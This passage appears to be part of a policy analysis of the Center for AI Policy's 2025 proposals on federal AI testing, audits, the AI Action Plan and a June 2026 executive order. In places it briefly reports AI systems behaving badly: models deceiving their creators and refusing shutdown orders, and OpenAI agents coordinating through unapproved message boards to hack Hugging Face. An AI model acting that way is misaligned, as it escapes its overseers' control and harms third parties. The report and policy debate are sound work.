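OMB therefore kept testing in place, as CAIP had asked. CAIP's letter probably had little influence, since OMB received it only 17 days before publishing the memos and was revising existing memos that already dealt with risk. The Federation of American Scientists found M-25-21 similar in some ways to the Biden memo it replaced, but thought it would produce less consistent results because it left more to each agency. A central testing office would also have reduced that inconsistency.

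### The misuse guidelines

CAIP also tried to improve AISI's work. On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, AISI released a second draft of its guidelines on preventing people from using powerful models to cause harm. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes the guidelines' practices as voluntary. CAIP had commented on the first draft in September 2024, and it was pleased that the second gave more detail, as it had suggested, on when in a model's life developers should take each step.

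The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) proposed five more changes:

- Companies should decide how much risk is unacceptable before they measure a model's risk.
- AISI should clarify which documents companies ought to share beyond their public transparency reports.
- Companies should promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith.
- Companies should report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse.
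- An appendix should give examples of ways to release a model, with different degrees of access and openness.

The first change was probably the most useful. A company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to decide that any risk it finds is acceptable, which is harder if it has already written down a limit. The fourth also fills a gap. If someone steals a model's weights, other companies and the government would want to know before the thief uses them.

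CAIP also asked for separate guidelines on technical risks, such as models escaping human control or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It had made much the same request in *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its response to the first draft. Even if AISI had adopted all of this advice, companies would not have had to follow it.

### From AISI to CAISI

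In its January explainer, Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the new administration to at least rename AISI, with more emphasis on innovation and American leadership. In June 2025, AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* describes CAISI's new mission as focused on standards, national security and competitiveness.

CAISI kept testing models. In May 2026 it announced agreements on national security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). Trump's June 2026 order kept testing voluntary, Michigan Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

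By November 2026, the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The center would need far more to coordinate model testing for every federal agency, as CAIP had wanted AISI to do.

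Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political appointees would soften its findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. The center had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, so the public would have trouble telling whether anyone had softened them.

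## What CAIP asked the AI Action Plan to add

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. CAIP's response of 11 March went further than its other requests that spring, because it asked the new administration to keep some of Biden's oversight measures and also add new ones. The plan published in July addressed many of the same topics but left out almost all of CAIP's proposals that would have imposed duties on AI companies.

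### The request for information

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited comments on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Anyone could send up to 15 pages on any AI policy topic by 15 March. The notice suggested about 20 topics, including explainability, cybersecurity, national security and export controls.

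It also described the plan's purpose as sustaining American dominance in AI and keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. A group that wanted new requirements therefore had to show that the requirements were necessary.

OSTP promised only to consider the comments. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, lists 10,068 published responses on its page *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. Each respondent had to agree that the government could reuse its text without attribution. A resemblance between the plan and one group's comment is therefore weak evidence of that group's influence.

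### CAIP's warnings

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened the summary of its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) by agreeing with the notice that the right policies could secure American leadership. But it argued that the country was not on that path because current AI was insecure and unreliable. It said its main proposal would promote "human flourishing and national security", two of the three goals in Order 14179. It left out the third, economic competitiveness, which a critic of new rules would probably have raised first.

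CAIP addressed the complaint about burdens by asking for a practical definition of frontier AI, so that national security rules would apply only to the largest and most dangerous models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes this request in its roundup of responses. CAIP described most other systems, including those that startups and academics tend to build, as relatively benign.

The evidence for CAIP's warnings was uneven. CAIP said AI was increasingly "able and willing" to coach terrorists and criminals in cyberattacks and the design of new bioweapons. The claim that AI was "able" had good support. Anthropic told OSTP that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. The company found this in its own tests and confirmed it in exercises with the American and British safety institutes.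 Whether a model is "willing" depends on its safeguards, which those results do not measure.

CAIP also said that advanced models deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down. It overstated how common this was, since by early 2025 researchers had seen such behavior mostly in tests designed to provoke it. The warning looks better supported now. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI agents using unapproved message boards to coordinate a large hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

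CAIP's most dramatic claims were forecasts. It expected AI to direct most American weapons, the energy grid and communications, and it quoted a former OpenAI researcher who thought extreme failures could resemble a "robot rebellion". The quotation shows that one insider was worried, but it is little evidence of how likely a rebellion is. CAIP didn't need it, since the evidence on bioweapons was enough to justify testing.

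### National security audits

CAIP's "number one priority" was third-party national security audits, in which someone outside the company examines an advanced model for dangers to the country. The summary explains their purpose but hardly any of the details. CAIP added some two weeks later in the Center for AI Policy's *The Elite Eight* (2025), a list of eight proposals that it timed for the college basketball playoffs. Together, the two documents give an incomplete design:

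- The audits would cover all new models above a "capability threshold", but CAIP did not say where to set it.
- "Independent experts" would do the work. CAIP did not explain who would choose, approve or pay them.
- The experts would test for national security risks. CAIP's warnings suggest that these include cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control, but it gave no list of tests.
- Security agencies would use the results. CAIP did not say whether the public would see any of them.
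- A company would have to demonstrate that its model was secure before deploying it. This implies that a model that failed would stay off the market, but CAIP named nobody to enforce the rule or hear an appeal.

CAIP had accepted a compute threshold for the BIS reporting rule, but a capability threshold suits an audit better because an audit happens after training. With a capability threshold, however, someone would have to test each model to learn whether it needed an audit. For example, a developer could run a short screening test and bring in auditors only if the model did well on tasks useful for making weapons.

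The unanswered question of who would pay the auditor matters because a company has a reason to play down dangers in its own model, and an auditor that depends on the company's fees may share that reason. A private auditor would also need security clearances or government help to get the necessary expertise, since much of what is known about nuclear and biological weapons is secret. CAIP's model bill of April 2025 did deal with enforcement, but only Congress could pass it.

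### Whether a president could require them

In its summary, CAIP urged the administration to "introduce" audits. CAIP's press release the next day, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), called them mandatory. The administration could have introduced voluntary audits immediately, but to make them mandatory it would have needed an existing statute that allowed this, and none fitted well.

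BIS had planned to use the Defense Production Act to collect test results. The government might have used the same power to demand reports from audits that companies had already commissioned. Requiring a company to hire an auditor, and especially keeping a model off the market, would be harder to describe as collecting information.

Federal contracts were a better option. A president has broad control over what agencies buy and could have told them to avoid developers whose models had not passed an outside audit. Most leading American developers want government customers, so the condition would have affected them. A company willing to give up those sales could still have refused the audit.

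The government can sometimes act more forcefully against a single model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not identify the legal power involved. Suspending one model is very different from imposing a permanent duty on every developer. A president could probably have required audits of government contractors, but a general audit requirement with a power to block releases needed legislation from Congress.

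### What other groups wanted

Many respondents wanted the government to test frontier models but mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government to keep supporting national security testing. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with a single "front door" to the government. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, asked for a fast and effective national security testing capacity.

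Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) came closer to CAIP's position. It also wanted powerful systems to stay under human control. According to CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly 67*, it proposed requiring government contractors that develop state-of-the-art models to demonstrate robust safeguards against the creation of bioweapons and other weapons of mass destruction. This was narrower than CAIP's request because it covered fewer dangers and applied only to contractors. It was also a better fit for an action plan, because the president could have carried out most of it without Congress.

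The Future of Life Institute asked for more than CAIP did, calling for a moratorium on developing systems that might escape human control.

In *The Elite Eight*, CAIP claimed that industry supported its proposed audits, and quoted Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum and Google. This was an overstatement, because the quotations support government testing and common protocols, but none endorses mandatory audits by outsiders before release. Google had asked OSTP for voluntary evaluations and opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets.

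### The other five requests

CAIP wanted the government to recognize frontier AI as essential infrastructure so that it could collect data on cyberattacks against AI developers. CAIP's newsletter described this as creating a new critical infrastructure sector, alongside sectors such as energy and water. The change was meant to bring developers under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to require companies in these sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that discovered the theft of a model's weights, for example, would have three days to tell CISA.

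This request was more practical than the one in January, when the Center for AI Policy had asked CISA to amend the law, because presidents have traditionally set the list of sectors by directive. But in June 2026, four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observed that nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. Two months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. CyberScoop reported that the designation would also give the industry access to federal services and tools, so developers would get something in return for reporting.

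CAIP's second request was for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to speed up research on explainability, the study of why a model gives a particular answer. CAIP thought academics had promising ideas but too little computing power, so it proposed investing in the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers access to computers and data, and setting aside more computing power for explainability. This research would also help auditors, because a model may behave well in every test but badly in a situation nobody thought to test. An auditor who understood the model's inner workings would be more likely to notice the problem.

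CAIP wanted more export-control agents because it blamed chip smuggling largely on a lack of staff at BIS. It asked the administration to work with Congress on an extra $75 million a year for hiring and a one-time $100 million for information technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* puts the agency's budget for fiscal year 2024 at $191 million, so the annual increase would have been about 39%. CAIP said BIS had requested the $75 million, but the Foundation says the agency requested a $32 million increase for 2025.

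The Foundation thought BIS most needed better technology, because its agents were relying on web searches and giant spreadsheets. The $100 million would have helped with that. The Center for Data Innovation doubted that export controls were slowing China much, but it still wanted BIS to enforce them better. The funding request was probably CAIP's least controversial.

CAIP also asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Emergency Response Program. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would take part in simulated emergencies and show how they would respond. In one exercise, an AI agent might attack several hospitals at once, and participants would have to work out who calls the developer and how quickly the developer can shut the agent down. CAIP modeled the program on Cyber Storm, the department's existing series of cyberattack exercises.

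CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes earlier exercises with AI companies, including one that tested a draft guide to handling AI security incidents. CAIP wanted such exercises to cover other dangers, such as biological threats and drone attacks, and wanted to make cooperation a condition of federal contracts and grants involving advanced AI. This was its best-developed request because it named a responsible agency, an existing program to copy, and an incentive that the president largely controlled.

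CAIP's last request was for the administration to protect civilians from drones by buying and distributing equipment to disable unauthorized ones, and by making sure that police had clear legal authority to use it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2025) also treats small drones as a growing threat to people and infrastructure in the United States. But CAIP went much further, predicting that small autonomous drones would soon threaten civilians as much as large strategic missiles do. That prediction needed far more evidence than the existence of a drone problem, because a single strategic missile can carry a nuclear warhead and destroy a city.

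### The plan of July 2025

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government rather than the private sector. This explains most of the differences between the plan and CAIP's requests.

| CAIP's request | Closest measure in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party national security audits | Government evaluations of frontier models, in partnership with developers | Partly met |
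| Cyber incident data through infrastructure status | A center for sharing information on AI security threats, but no new sector for frontier AI | Partly met |
| Faster NSF explainability research | A research program on interpretability, control and robustness, with NSF as a partner | Met |
| More export-control agents | Stronger enforcement and monitoring of chips abroad, but no promise of more agents | Partly met |
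| Developers' participation in emergency planning | Better preparation for AI incidents, with industry as a partner, but no duty to participate | Partly met |
| Defense against drones | None | Absent |

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the sections on national security evaluations, interpretability, incident response and export enforcement. He also cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

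The plan put DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in charge of a program on interpretability (another name for explainability). In its *AI Forge Report* (2026), DARPA describes a program for all three research areas and hopes that frontier AI companies will invest in them too. CAIP had asked for NSF to do this work, but which agency does the research matters less than whether it gets done.

The plan came closest to CAIP's first priority with its evaluations. They gave the government a chance to learn about dangers, as CAIP wanted, but developers could decline to take part. Anthropic and the Institute for Progress had also asked for government evaluations, so CAIP can't claim much credit for them.

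### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a more formal system for testing models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design it. The agencies would create classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

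A developer could ask whether a model it was still building would qualify. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose these partners together.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes requiring a license or other permission to release a model.

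Like CAIP's proposal, the order selected models by their capabilities and let security agencies examine them before release. But it relied on government testers, while CAIP wanted outside experts. The order also made participation voluntary and set no standard that a model had to meet, while CAIP wanted every developer above the threshold to take part and dangerous models to stay off the market.

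It was also narrower, because it covered models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing dangerous viruses could fall outside it. This is a serious gap, because the bioweapons warning was among CAIP's best supported.

There is a reasonable case for the voluntary approach. The administration could start without waiting for Congress, and the NSA has secret knowledge of cyberattacks that most private auditors lack. Companies may also share more if the government cannot use what they reveal to block a release. They may also feel unable to refuse. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, participation could become almost mandatory in practice because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

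The argument for CAIP's approach is that a voluntary system works least well for companies with something to hide. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to participate, if the definition of covered models was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It suggested that Congress might consider federal testing requirements. A legal duty to test would also apply equally to competitors, so a careful company would not lose time to one that skipped the tests.

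One weakness of mandatory testing is that it depends on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory evaluations by CAISI, the government's AI testing center. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a model, and developers could have released theirs if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. The outside auditors CAIP proposed would have spread the work among more people, but they would still have needed clearances and independence from the companies.

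The Federation of American Scientists' article proposes using federally funded research centers as third-party assessors under the June order, which might solve both problems. These centers work for the government and would not depend on developers for income, and some already handle classified research. This seems better than either the order or CAIP's original proposal, provided that developers had to participate.

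Trump followed the order on 5 June with a memorandum on AI for national security. In it, he told agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement is close to the test of human control that CAIP had wanted OMB to keep for government purchases. The memorandum covers only the systems that national security agencies use, not everything a developer releases.

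The offices responsible were small. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reported in August 2026 that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had reportedly led much of the order's drafting, had a few dozen employees and had recently lost some of its AI staff. The voluntary approach soon changed, since the framework Conner described in October came only four months after the order.
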